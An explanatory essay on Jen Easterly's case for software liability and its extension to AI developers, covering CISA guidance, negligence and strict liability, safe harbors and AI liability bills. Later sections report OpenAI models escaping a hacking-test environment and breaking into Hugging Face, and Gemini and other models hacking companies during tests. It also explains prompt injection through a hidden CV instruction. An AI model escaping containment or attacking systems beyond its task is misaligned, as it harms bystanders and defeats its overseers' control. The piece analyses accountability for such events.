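# Jen Easterly's case for software maker liability and what it means for AI developers

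## Easterly's case for making software companies answer for insecure products

Jen Easterly directed the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from 2021 to January 2025. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, advises companies and public bodies and helps them protect their computer systems, but it has few powers to compel them. Before joining CISA, Easterly had a career in the Army, worked in the White House twice, and then ran Morgan Stanley's defenses against cyberattack. In January 2026 she became chief executive of RSAC, which runs a large annual security conference.

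As director, she argued that companies selling insecure software should bear the cost of the resulting harm, partly through liability, a legal duty to pay for it. Lawyers had discussed the idea for decades. *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024), from the DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, covers 123 articles and essays on it, the oldest from 1967. Easterly gave the idea the backing of the government's cyber defense chief and linked it to the history of car safety.

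### The argument of February 2023

Easterly made the case twice in one month, first in a *Foreign Affairs* article with Eric Goldstein, a senior colleague at CISA, and then in a speech at Carnegie Mellon University on 27 February. The speech, *Unsafe at Any CPU Speed*, whose title plays on that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous cars, began with the Chinese balloon that a US fighter had shot down a few weeks earlier. The whole country had followed the balloon, but Chinese intrusions into American computer networks, which she thought far more dangerous, rarely made the news.

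She said those intrusions are "a symptom, rather than a cause", and that the cause is unsafe technology. Products are sold with dozens or thousands of vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can use to get in or do damage. The harm is hard to see because it is spread across separate incidents over years. A school district closes temporarily, a hospital sends a patient elsewhere, and a 160-year-old college shuts for good after criminals lock up its data for ransom. Many victims never report the attack.

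In 2023 Easterly focused mostly on why companies keep selling insecure products, arguing that they gain more from low costs, new features and an early release than from safety. She later explained why customers keep buying them. In *The End of Cybersecurity*, her *Foreign Affairs* essay of October 2025, she wrote that most buyers have no practical way to judge whether software is secure. They have to take the vendor's word for it, so vendors compete on what buyers can see. In May 2026 she told Jake Sullivan and Jon Finer (2026), in *America’s Cybersecurity Crisis Starts With Software*, that software is a "credence good", the economists' term for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Buyers' inability to judge security is the strongest part of her argument, because it explains why competition alone does not fix the problem.

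The burden then falls on consumers and small organizations, who know least about the threat and can do least about it. People have come to see this as normal, which Easterly described using a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Vaughan's term, "normalization of deviance", means that people stop noticing they are breaking their own safety rules. Easterly's example was Patch Tuesday, the day each month when system administrators expect a new batch of fixes. She wanted people who criticize a breached company for not installing a patch to ask why the product had needed so many.

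Her alternative was software that is secure by design and secure by default. The first means building software from the start so that whole classes of vulnerability are absent or rare. The second means delivering it safe to use, with protective features switched on at no extra charge. To support the second, she cited how many people used multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Apple, which had made it the default, reported that 95% of iCloud users had it. Microsoft reported about a quarter of its business customers, and Twitter fewer than 3% of its users. The three services differ in other ways too, but it is hard to attribute such a wide gap to the users.

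Google (2023) quoted the *Foreign Affairs* article at length and endorsed its diagnosis, but the remedies it proposed were better engineering and international cooperation on rules. Its post did not discuss legal liability.

### What she asked the law to do

At Carnegie Mellon Easterly named three things that government could work to bring about through legislation.

- A ban on liability disclaimers: it would "prevent technology manufacturers from disclaiming liability by contract". A disclaimer is a term by which the seller refuses responsibility for losses its product causes.
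- "Higher standards of care for software in specific critical infrastructure entities", such as power or water companies. The standard of care is the level of precaution the law expects, and a company that falls below it is negligent.
- A safe harbor for companies that "securely develop and maintain their software products and services". A company that could show it had followed the stated practices would be shielded from liability.

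The parts depend on one another. Without the first, a vendor can use contract terms to avoid the second. The third, a safe harbor, defines when the vendor has done enough, which is why DFRLab describes it as a ceiling on what liability demands. A law can also set a floor by listing practices so bad that a court presumes negligence when it finds them.

Easterly said regulation was one tool and "not a panacea". She called the government's purchasing power one of its most effective tools, since a federal agency can refuse to buy software whose maker does not meet its security terms. She also praised companies by name for making changes unprompted, and CISA later built a voluntary Secure by Design pledge on that approach.

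Within days, her three proposals appeared, slightly altered, in the White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023). Easterly wanted to stop manufacturers from disclaiming liability, but the White House proposed stopping only those "with market power", and only from "fully disclaiming" it. Small vendors could therefore still disclaim all liability, and large ones could still disclaim some. Easterly tied higher standards of care to critical infrastructure, while the strategy tied them to "specific high-risk scenarios", which depend more on how people use the software than on who they are. The safe harbor is nearly the same in both, except that the White House said it should draw on existing guidance, such as the Secure Software Development Framework from the government's standards institute, NIST, and should change as methods improve. The strategy also would not hold volunteers liable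 for open-source components that companies later build into commercial products.

Biden's liability proposal did not lead to a statute. In the White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan* (2023), released that July, the first task on liability was a legal symposium at which the Office of the National Cyber Director would explore possible frameworks. In its last days the Biden administration went back to using the government's purchasing power, with an executive order that required federal software vendors to submit evidence of their development practices. A month into President Trump's second term, Dempsey (2025), who teaches law at Berkeley, argued in *The MAGA Case for Software Liability* that Trump had good reasons of his own to revive the proposal, beginning with Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. Dempsey acknowledged that one would normally presume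 the proposal dead, since the new administration had promised to repeal its predecessor's rules. In May 2026 Easterly was still describing software liability as something the country had never tried.

### Why injured customers seldom win

Anyone with a claim can go to an American court, but the case for a new software law is that customers who do so face three obstacles, each of which makes the others worse.

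Easterly told Sullivan and Finer's listeners to look at their own companies' software agreements, and said she was willing to bet they would find a sentence placing the entire risk on the buyer. Courts usually enforce such terms between businesses.

A customer who cannot sue under the contract may try suing in tort, which covers wrongs that do not depend on a contract. But tort law developed around physical injury and property damage. Under the economic loss rule, courts in most states refuse to award damages in negligence for a purely financial loss and refer the plaintiff back to the contract, which contains the disclaimer. Most losses from a cyberattack are financial, such as lost business, ransom, and the cost of cleaning up.

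A customer who gets past that as well must still show that the vendor was careless. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that lawyers have struggled to define the standard of care for software development. Few cases reach judgment, so few judges have defined it, and the next plaintiff has no settled definition to rely on.

As a result, victims bear their own losses. A speaker in the Federalist Society's *Liability in the Digital Ecosystem*, a webinar on the strategy, cited two well-known cases in which users bore the damage, the break-ins through Microsoft's Exchange email server and those through Log4j, a widely used logging component. Log4j is open-source, so under the White House's version a victim would have had to pursue the companies that built it into their products rather than its developers.

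### An invented example

In this invented example, a vendor's product has a flaw that would cost $2 million to fix. Each of its 10,000 customers has a 1% chance every year of losing $100,000 to an attacker who uses the flaw. On average, 100 customers a year lose a total of $10 million. The size of each loss is realistic. DFRLab cites a CISA review in which estimates of the median cost of an incident ranged from $50,000 to $250,000. Estimates of the average ranged from $400,000 to $7 million because a few incidents are enormous. For simplicity, the fix removes the risk completely, and the vendor loses no sales when customers are attacked.

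| Legal rule | Vendor's cost without the fix | Vendor's cost with the fix | Vendor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Nothing | $2 million | Leaves the flaw |
| Liability for customers' losses | $10 million a year | $2 million | Fixes it |
| Liability, with a safe harbor that requires this fix | $10 million a year | $2 million, plus protection from suits over flaws it misses | Fixes it |
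| Liability, with a safe harbor that omits this fix | Only the cost of the listed practices | The same, plus $2 million | Leaves the flaw |

In the first row, everyone is worse off than they need to be. The fix costs $200 per customer and saves each one an expected $1,000 a year. Customers would gladly pay for it, but they can't tell the repaired product from a rival's unrepaired one that sells for $200 less, so the vendor that makes the fix loses the sale.

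Liability changes the vendor's decision only if enough victims collect. If 20 of the 100 recover their losses in full, the vendor pays $2 million, the same as the fix would have cost. If fewer do, a vendor looking one year ahead still saves money by not fixing the flaw. This is a real weakness of liability, because so many attacks go unreported.

A court could reach the answer in the second row with a formula Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947. A party is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Here B is $2 million, and P times L, summed over 10,000 customers, is $10 million. Showing that competitors also left such flaws unfixed would not help the vendor. DFRLab cites an older Hand case about tugboats that went to sea without radios and missed storm warnings. Hand ruled that a whole industry may lag behind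 what reasonable care requires, which is close to Easterly's complaint about what people have come to accept.

The last row of the table shows that the safe harbor's effect on security depends heavily on its list of requirements. If a vendor can meet them and leave the flaw unfixed, it gains protection from lawsuits without making its customers any safer from attack.

Averages also hide the risk that one attacker can use the same flaw against every customer in the same week, bringing the bill to $1 billion. A car maker's defective part does not usually fail in every car at once. In *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, Musser (2025) criticizes most American proposals for focusing on the standard of care and neglecting what happens after a court finds a developer liable. Any workable statute would need to address the risk of simultaneous losses, whether through a cap on damages,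 compulsory insurance or a safe harbor for which careful companies can realistically qualify.

### How far software is like a car

Easterly told the Carnegie Mellon audience that for the first half of the twentieth century, people blamed car accidents on bad drivers, but that nobody now would buy a car without seat belts or pay extra to have them fitted. She said the producer of a defective car part is generally liable even if a driver's mistake exposed the defect, and cited the litigation against Takata, whose airbags killed more than 30 people, often after minor collisions. The Federalist Society's speaker also compared software to cars, saying that early motorists, like software buyers today, had no remedy until judges decided this had to change.

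The comparison implies stricter legal liability than Easterly asks for. Car makers face strict liability for many defects, which means they pay even if they were careful. A standard of care and a safe harbor both depend on how careful the company was, so her proposal would treat software makers more leniently than the law treats Takata.

The Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, replied to the *Foreign Affairs* article in *CISA Says We Need a New Cybersecurity Model*. The Alliance welcomed much of the article but objected that defending critical infrastructure will not be as simple as buckling a seat belt. Engineers had shown that seat belts save lives before governments required them, whereas the Alliance saw virtually no evidence that existing cybersecurity regulation works. It is fair to ask for such evidence, and Easterly's best response is probably that it exists for certain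 kinds of flaw.

A deeper difference is that nobody was trying to make Takata's airbags explode, whereas a software flaw nearly always leads to harm through someone who chooses to commit a crime. DFRLab asks whether it is fair to hold a vendor equally responsible when the intruder is a foreign intelligence service and when it is an ordinary thief. Easterly answers that the intruders are less formidable than their reputations. The gravest threat she dealt with at CISA came from Chinese military hackers who had hidden in water, power and transport systems, and by her account they got in through basic defects in routers, switches and firewalls. Similarly, American courts have held landlords liable when an intruder came in through an entrance they had left unsecured, because that is exactly the danger a lock is meant to prevent. This argument works well for common, well-understood flaws. It does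 not cover cases where a spy agency discovers a new flaw in a carefully built product, and under a standard of care that vendor should win its case.

Easterly and the White House both conceded that no one can write software without flaws. If every vulnerability led to a lawsuit, companies would be liable for flaws they could not have prevented, and small ones would stop selling. The proposed answer is to make companies liable only for flaws they could have avoided. Dempsey's test is whether the flaw would have been there if the developer had used any of the reasonably available methods that eliminate its whole class. Such methods exist for several classes. By Easterly's figure, about two-thirds of known vulnerabilities are memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes parts of the computer's memory that it should not touch. Programmers keep making these errors in older languages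 such as C and C++, but newer languages such as Rust prevent them. Google put 1.5 million lines of Rust into one version of its Android phone software and found no memory-safety vulnerabilities in them. Meanwhile, 15 types of weakness appeared on every annual list of the most dangerous ones from 2019 to 2023.

Dempsey's test also guards against a weakness in Easterly's wording, which would protect companies for following secure practices. DFRLab notes that Microsoft has long promoted such practices and has still had severe breaches. In *Standards for Software Liability*, an earlier paper, Dempsey proposed a floor based on known weaknesses in the product itself, with a safe harbor only for flaws above that floor.

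The test is hard to apply to old code, because a court will not call a precaution reasonable if nobody can afford it. Google alone has hundreds of millions of lines of C and C++ in active use, and Dempsey reported in early 2025 that researchers at Google and Apple thought a wholesale rewrite was impractical.

### Europe's law and the arrival of AI repair

Easterly continued to support the liability proposal after leaving government. In a June 2025 interview with Brianna Rosen for the *Just Security Podcast*, she called for a regime that holds vendors accountable when they do not follow secure development practices and protects those that do. She also approved of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, though she was somewhat reluctant about regulation in general because she had seen overlapping rules at Morgan Stanley turn risk management into box-checking.

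The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and it is due to apply in full from December 2027. It sets security requirements for software and connected devices on the European market. Makers must design them securely, ship them with safe settings and supply security updates, and authorities can fine those that do not. A separate EU law, the Product Liability Directive, covers compensation for victims. The Act is therefore the kind of regulation Easterly had called no panacea, but she liked it because its technical requirements were close to CISA's own principles and because she hoped it would set a worldwide standard, as Europe's privacy law had led many multinational companies to change their conduct.

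In *The End of Cybersecurity*, Easterly wrote that much of the software that runs critical infrastructure is decades old, and that rewriting it securely had been too slow and expensive to make business sense. She argued that AI could change that. If it could find and repair flaws across whole systems, most of the industry that exists to compensate for bad software would no longer be needed. According to SC Media's *Expert says AI could make cybersecurity teams obsolete*, she told a conference in San Diego that breaches could become uncommon, provided that people build and govern the AI itself securely.

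By May 2026 Easterly was more confident. Anthropic and OpenAI had released models to selected defenders that spring. She had not used them, but users had told her they were "a step change" in finding vulnerabilities. She told Sullivan and Finer that she expected cyber risk to fall significantly within two to three years. She also expected serious disruption before then, because adversaries would have similar tools within about a year, and she pointed out that finding a flaw is much easier than fixing it.

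Cheaper repair strengthens the legal case for liability. In Hand's formula, the burden of precaution falls, and the probability of harm rises because attackers use the same tools. A vendor therefore ought to fix flaws it could once reasonably have left alone. But lower costs do not by themselves give the vendor a reason to fix them. If AI cut the cost in the invented example from $2 million to $200,000, a vendor with no liability and customers who cannot tell secure software from insecure software would still save $200,000 by doing nothing. Easterly is optimistic about the technology, but she said in the same interview that she thought a liability regime "could make the most difference".

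## How Easterly and CISA applied the argument to AI

Within six weeks of the Carnegie Mellon speech, Easterly made the same argument about AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few months earlier, and its rivals were rushing to release their own products. At the Atlantic Council in April 2023, she compared this rush to the "original sin of the internet", whose builders had neglected security and left a multibillion-dollar industry to add it later. According to The Record's *CISA director*, she also contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which governments controlled and had good reason not to use, whereas companies were putting AI into use "without any legal barriers, without any regulation".

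On 5 May, at Vanderbilt University, Easterly called AI the most powerful capability of our time and said she believed it would also be the "most powerful weapon of our time". CyberScoop's *Top US cyber official warns AI may be the 'most powerful weapon'* quoted her describing the consequences of putting speed before security as "pretty steep but not existential" so far, but she thought AI was different. She favored "smart use of regulation" and, according to the National Law Review's *CISA Director Urges Regulation of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), said the country must not repeat the mistakes it had made with the internet, software and social media.

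Easterly conflated two separate worries in her Vanderbilt speech. The first, from her argument about software, was about products that let attackers in. The second was about criminals and terrorists who would ask an AI model to help them make cyber, chemical or biological weapons, and a model that helps them may have no security flaw.

At the end of May, more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence warning that AI might cause human extinction. Easterly replied the next day that if they believed it, they should do something about it. VOA's *Key US Official Calls for Tech Companies to 'Do Something' About AI* quotes her asking them to "think about self-regulation" and ways to slow down while the government prepared its rules.

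### What CISA asked of AI makers

Christine Lai, CISA's AI security lead, and Jonathan Spring, a senior technical adviser, set out the agency's engineering advice in August 2023 in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They complained that discussions of AI "often swirl with mysticism". AI is a type of software, they wrote, so its makers should follow the practices the security community already expects of software makers.

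They wrote that AI makers should give each known vulnerability a public identifier, as software makers do through a catalog called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so that everyone can tell which flaw a warning refers to. AI makers should also list AI models in a software bill of materials, an inventory of a product's components, along with everything the models depend on, including data. If someone discovered that an attacker had tampered with a public dataset, a hospital could then check whether its diagnostic tool was trained on it. Programs that open model files should be written in memory-safe languages and should guard against malicious code hidden in the files.

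Lai and Spring admitted that some problems would remain after AI makers had done all this. An attacker can alter an image so that a model misreads it, which could hide an object from a security camera or make a self-driving car misbehave. Ordinary software also has to check its inputs, but in practice this is a different problem. People can also extract training data from some models, so a cautious company would restrict access to a model as tightly as access to its training data.

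They think these problems matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, because until then an attacker will take an easier route. That was sensible advice for image classifiers, but it is less reassuring for a model that reads incoming email and acts on it, because attacking that model can be as easy as sending an email.

In October 2023, CISA and its partner agencies extended their main secure-by-design guidance, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, to makers of AI systems and models. It sets out three principles: makers should take ownership of their customers' security, be open about their record, and have top executives lead the effort. The agencies expected that some detailed practices would need to change for AI, but not the principles. The guidance was voluntary, though Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* described it as a step toward the Biden administration's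 goal of making software manufacturers liable. In a footnote, the agencies defined "safety" as protecting customers from malicious cyber activity. That definition leaves out harm a model causes without an attacker and harm to people who are not customers.

In November, agencies from 18 countries endorsed a fuller document, a set of guidelines developed by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). CISA said the guidelines complemented existing US voluntary commitments on AI and covered all AI systems, not just the most advanced models. NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* contains the clearest official version of Easterly's argument as applied to AI. According to the guidelines, users "do not typically have sufficient visibility and/or expertise" to judge or address the risks, so the companies that provide AI components should take responsibility for the security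 of everyone further down the supply chain.

The agencies wrote that when a provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell users what risk they are accepting and advise them how to use the component securely. This comes close to the contract terms that Easterly dislikes, because the customer still bears the loss if something goes wrong. A clear warning is still better than a disclaimer, because a customer who understands it can limit how they use the product or decide not to buy it.

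On the day of the endorsement, Easterly repeated to reporters her complaint that consumers are left to patch vulnerable products. "We can't live in that world with AI," she said, according to Fox News.

### Higher standards, but no call for AI liability

Easterly's continued calls for liability were about software. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, she backed creating a liability regime through legislation (Mitchell, *Easterly pushes for software ‘liability regime’*, 2024). Friedman's *Easterly emphasizes power of artificial intelligence for software security* (2025), which covered her remarks at a Lawfare event on security by design in October 2025, opened with her hopes that AI could repair software.

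In May 2026, Easterly told Sullivan and Finer that because AI models are powerful and unpredictable, the companies developing them "have a real burden they should be bearing" to put security first. She said they could no longer transfer risk to customers, as the software industry had done for 40 years. She hoped for "legislative solutions on the AI side" but did not say what they should contain. In the same interview, she praised Anthropic and OpenAI for limiting access to their strongest cyber models when no regulation required it, which is in some tension with her argument that software vendors have little incentive to put security first.

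Two months later OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and one of them was an unreleased model with reduced safeguards. They escaped the test environment and reached Hugging Face through the open internet while pursuing the test's objective.

OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded mildly. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes him praising OpenAI's help with the investigation and arguing that no company can solve AI safety by working in secret.

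In *Guardrails Aren't Optional*, her July 2026 response, Easterly called the incident "a BIG deal" and gave both companies credit for disclosing it. She wrote that developers of the most capable systems should be held to the "highest standards" for evaluation, secure test environments, independent red teaming (in which outsiders attack a system to find its weaknesses), release criteria, monitoring and disclosure. She added that guardrails at a few American companies would not be enough, because capable models, including Chinese ones that anyone can download, were spreading around the world. She did not mention liability or say who should enforce these standards or what should happen to a company that falls short.

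Easterly does not appear to have said that AI developers should be legally liable for the harm their models cause. Her software proposals arguably cover them already, since her agency insisted that AI is software. On that reading, an AI developer whose product let an attacker in would lose the protection of its disclaimer and be held to a standard of care like any other vendor. But this is an inference from her position, and it applies only to security flaws.

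The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, went further when CISA asked for comments on its secure-by-design guidance. Its *Response to CISA Request for Information on Secure by Design AI Software* starts from the same principles and recommends licensing, auditing and liability for AI developers. It is therefore a better source than anything by Easterly for the claim that secure by design implies liability for AI. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on technology policy, also linked software liability to AI. Its *Liability Rules and Standards* notes that the National Cybersecurity Strategy had set out in broad terms who should be liable for insecure software, and that the public comments the agency received showed a need for similar clarity about AI.

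### What AI has in common with other software

Easterly's case depends on buyers being unable to judge what they are buying, which is at least as true of AI. A company can test a model on a thousand ordinary requests and learn little about how it will handle one written by an attacker. Developers also have trouble inspecting their models, because no human wrote the rules a model follows. But they know far more than their customers about the training data, test results and any earlier incidents.

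As with software, much of the loss falls on other people. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) made this point about Anthropic's restricted release of its cyber model. A single company has limited staff and expertise, so it will miss things. If it misses something in the software that runs a hospital or a power grid, the people harmed will have had no say in the decision.

Ordinary security practice also covers much of what can go wrong. Lai and Spring pointed out that an attacker who wants to change a model's output can either trick the model or break into the computer it runs on, and security engineers know how to resist the second kind of attack. Even Easterly's demand for secure test environments is partly familiar, since engineers have long had to run dangerous programs in isolation. A court could judge all of these precautions by the standard of care for software,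 to the extent that one exists.

### Where AI differs

A programmer can usually fix an ordinary program by finding and rewriting the faulty instructions, but a model's behavior comes from training, so there may be no faulty instructions to rewrite. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 NCSC post by David C, explains what this means for prompt injection, a common flaw.

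SQL injection is an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database carries them out. Programmers can prevent it completely by writing queries so that the database never treats a user's text as a command. Prompt injection similarly gets a language model to follow commands hidden in data. For example, when a recruiter asks a model to score a CV, the applicant may have hidden a line in it telling the model to approve the candidate. Developers can't prevent this the same way, because a language model receives commands and data as a single run of text and predicts what comes next. They can mark the CV as data or train the model to favor the recruiter's instructions, but these measures only make the attack harder and don't rule it out. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way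 programmers fixed SQL injection.

Prompt injection is a serious problem for Dempsey's test, under which a developer is liable for a flaw only if a reasonably available method would have eliminated that whole class of flaws. No such method exists for prompt injection, so no developer would be liable for it if courts applied the test literally.

The best reply comes from David C's own advice to assume that an attacker can confuse the model and to limit the damage this can do. A model that reads email from strangers should have no more power than a company would give those strangers. If the remaining risk is too great, the company should not use a language model for that job. A court can judge such choices with Learned Hand's formula, counting lost convenience as part of the burden of precaution. A company that lets its email assistant make payments unsupervised might well be negligent, even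 though nobody knows how to fix the model itself.

This reply weakens the case for holding AI developers liable, because the deployer often decides what the assistant may do. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks that leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting and deploying models may deserve a share. She also responds to the worry that victims could never prove what went wrong inside a model. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), she points out that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. This approach works when the outcome is plainly wrong, but helps less when a model gives bad advice that a careful expert might also have given.

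Easterly's argument is harder to apply to misuse. In an ordinary breach, a criminal exploits a flaw in a product to harm the customer who bought it. When someone uses an AI model to plan an attack, the criminal is the customer, and the model may be working as its developer intended. People do not usually expect toolmakers to pay for crimes committed with their tools.

Mackenzie Arnold replied in a statement for the Senate that the law cannot deter people who already know they are committing a crime, while AI developers and some deployers have the most control over whether those people get powerful systems. Unlike a crowbar maker, a developer can check who its users are, refuse dangerous requests and watch for abuse. The reply is much weaker for models that anyone can download, because the developer gives up most of that control on release. It also leads to stricter rules than Easterly's.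 LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends that Congress make developers strictly liable for some of the worst misuse, including attacks on critical infrastructure, so even a careful developer would have to pay.

A model can also cause harm with no criminal involved, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI told them to, but people at the company made the decisions that led up to the attack, such as reducing the safeguards on one model and relying on that test environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by the models on 27 June, and that the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. That does not prove carelessness, since they did not know what would follow, but it gives a court human decisions to examine. Because no criminal is involved, this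 kind of case is in one respect closer to Takata's airbags than an ordinary breach is.

Hugging Face was also a bystander, because the break-in resulted from another company's test and not from anything it had bought. Easterly's proposed ban on disclaimers would have made no difference to it, since a stranger who has signed nothing has no contract to be freed from. American courts have long heard claims from such strangers. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* gives the example of dynamite blasting, where a company pays for the damage its debris does, however careful it was. But if a stranger's loss is purely financial, the economic loss rule may still bar the claim, and the stranger has no contract to sue under instead.

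The economics also change when AI harms people who did not buy it. Reliable security labels might help the buyers in Easterly's account, but they would not help bystanders, because even a perfectly informed customer has little reason to pay for someone else's safety. The case for making the developer pay for such harm is therefore stronger than Easterly's case for software, but it rests on a different argument.

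## The case for making AI developers liable

People who want AI developers to pay for the harm their models cause argue that developers know the most about their models and can usually prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else. They also argue that developers will spend too little on prevention as long as other people bear the losses.

Legal economists call whoever can avoid an accident at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider". Guido Calabresi, who developed the idea in 1970, thought the law should generally place the loss on that party, which would then take any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. OpenAI could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face by securing one test environment. Leaving prevention to potential victims would require every company on the internet to be able to withstand OpenAI's models. The NTIA raised the same idea when it asked whether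 those better able to identify and reduce AI risks should bear more of the responsibility.

This view has supporters in both parties, although President Trump has urged restraint on regulation so the country can compete with China. His own Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told a House committee in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is to make AI companies "liable for what they build and generate" (Uren, *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*, 2026). Two weeks later Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, described an AI product that crashes a hospital emergency room because its maker was reckless. "It's the people who made it who should be responsible," he said (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, objected that companies were writing their own rules while their models hacked other companies. She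 said that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

### Where the supporters start from

Most of these people drew their argument from outside the debate about software. Tom Uren's argument is the closest to Easterly's. In his cybersecurity newsletter, which Lawfare republishes, he treats the year's break-ins by AI models as foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented. Easterly similarly complains of flaws that software makers could have avoided. The Future of Life Institute's argument, made in its reply to CISA, also started from software.

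Bruce Schneier, a security expert, has called for software liability since the early 2000s, but *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) argues from the law on publishers and employers. A newspaper is liable for what it prints, and a company for what its employees do on its behalf. Schneier cites a German court that held Google liable for its AI search summaries, and a Canadian case in which Air Canada had to honor a discount its chatbot had promised. "AI agents are agents of the person or organization that deploys them," he writes. His rule would therefore mainly make deployers liable, such as Air Canada. It would still apply to OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was running its own models.

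Senator Josh Hawley argues from consumer products. His office quotes a comparison with a defective toy car: if the car injures a child, the parents can sue its maker. Another supporter of his 2025 bill, quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, does not want Congress to repeat the legal shield it gave social media companies. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, bases his argument on the old rules for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting.

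The case for AI liability therefore doesn't depend on the comparison with software. But its supporters disagree about who should pay and how badly a company must behave to be held liable. Hawley used the word "reckless" at the hearing, a standard that would excuse a developer that was merely careless.

### Negligence or strict liability

To prove negligence, in practice, a victim has to name a precaution the developer should have taken and show that it would have prevented the harm. This is feasible when the fault lies in the systems around the model, such as a test environment with a route to the internet. It is much harder when the fault lies in the training, because often nobody knows which change would have prevented the behavior, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

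Negligence has another weakness that matters more for AI than for ordinary software. A court can judge whether a developer took a known precaution, but it can hardly judge whether the developer should have done more research to find a better one, or should have trained such a capable model at all. A developer that takes every precaution a court would recognize therefore owes nothing, however large the remaining risk. Strict liability would also make it pay for harm it causes despite those precautions, giving it a reason to look for new ones and to hold a model back if it finds none. This is a large part of Weil's argument for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

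The drawback is that a careful developer would pay as much for each accident as a careless one, even for accidents that a deployer could have prevented more cheaply. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, suggests a compromise. He would impose strict liability on developers and deployers only for serious physical injury or death resulting from an AI-related cyber incident (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

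Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, included both rules in the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill that would treat AI systems as products. A victim could win by proving that the developer was careless in its design or warnings, or that the product did not match an express promise. A victim could also win under strict liability by proving that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous. A court could infer a defect from the kind of accident, as in Lior's example of the self-driving car that runs a red light.

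The bill would remove two of the obstacles software customers face. It counts financial injury as harm, so the economic loss rule would not defeat a claim, and it bars contract terms that waive or unreasonably limit liability. The second provision closely resembles Easterly's proposed ban on disclaimers, although the sponsors' findings discuss teenagers harmed by chatbots and do not mention software security.

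### What a safe harbor would have to list

A safe harbor for AI is difficult to write because good practice can change within months. U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, tried to write one in the *RISE Act of 2025*. The bill would give some AI developers immunity from civil suits over errors that arise when licensed professionals, such as doctors and engineers, use an AI product. PYMNTS reports that a developer would qualify only if it published its key design specifications and a model card, a technical document that describes the product.

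Lummis dealt with changing practice by tying the requirement to competitors. In the text reproduced by congress.wiki, the model card must describe matters such as training data, test methods, limitations and safeguards "as rigorously as or more rigorously than industry peers". The standard therefore rises when competitors improve, but it stays low if they all neglect the same risk. Learned Hand refused to accept such shared neglect as an excuse from the tugboat owners. The standard also requires developers to describe risks, not to reduce them. A candid model card may help a doctor decide whether to trust a product, but it does not help a bystander. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no action on the bill since Lummis introduced it in June 2025.

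A safe harbor that dealt with the intrusions of 2026 would have to list practices for developers to follow. It might require them to cut hacking tests off from the internet, to stop a test when a monitor raises an alarm, and to let outsiders check that they do both. It could also give every developer a fixed number of days to correct any weakness exposed by an incident at another company. That would keep the list partly up to date without a new law, but an agency would still have to revise it often and withdraw protection from companies that met only an old version.

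Under the AI LEAD Act's simpler approach, a court may count compliance with safety regulations in the developer's favor, but compliance does not settle the case. This gives developers less certainty than a safe harbor would, but it also keeps them from avoiding liability for a dangerous product just because they complied with an outdated rule.

### The intrusions of 2026 and the hacking law

Models from companies other than OpenAI have also broken into other people's systems. Uren lists incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, whose Gemini model hacked three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September, Ohm said the published reports on OpenAI's incidents "would read like a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

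The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, may not apply. It requires knowing or intentional access, and under Justice Department policy prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at OpenAI told the models to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not use the current law to bring a charge.

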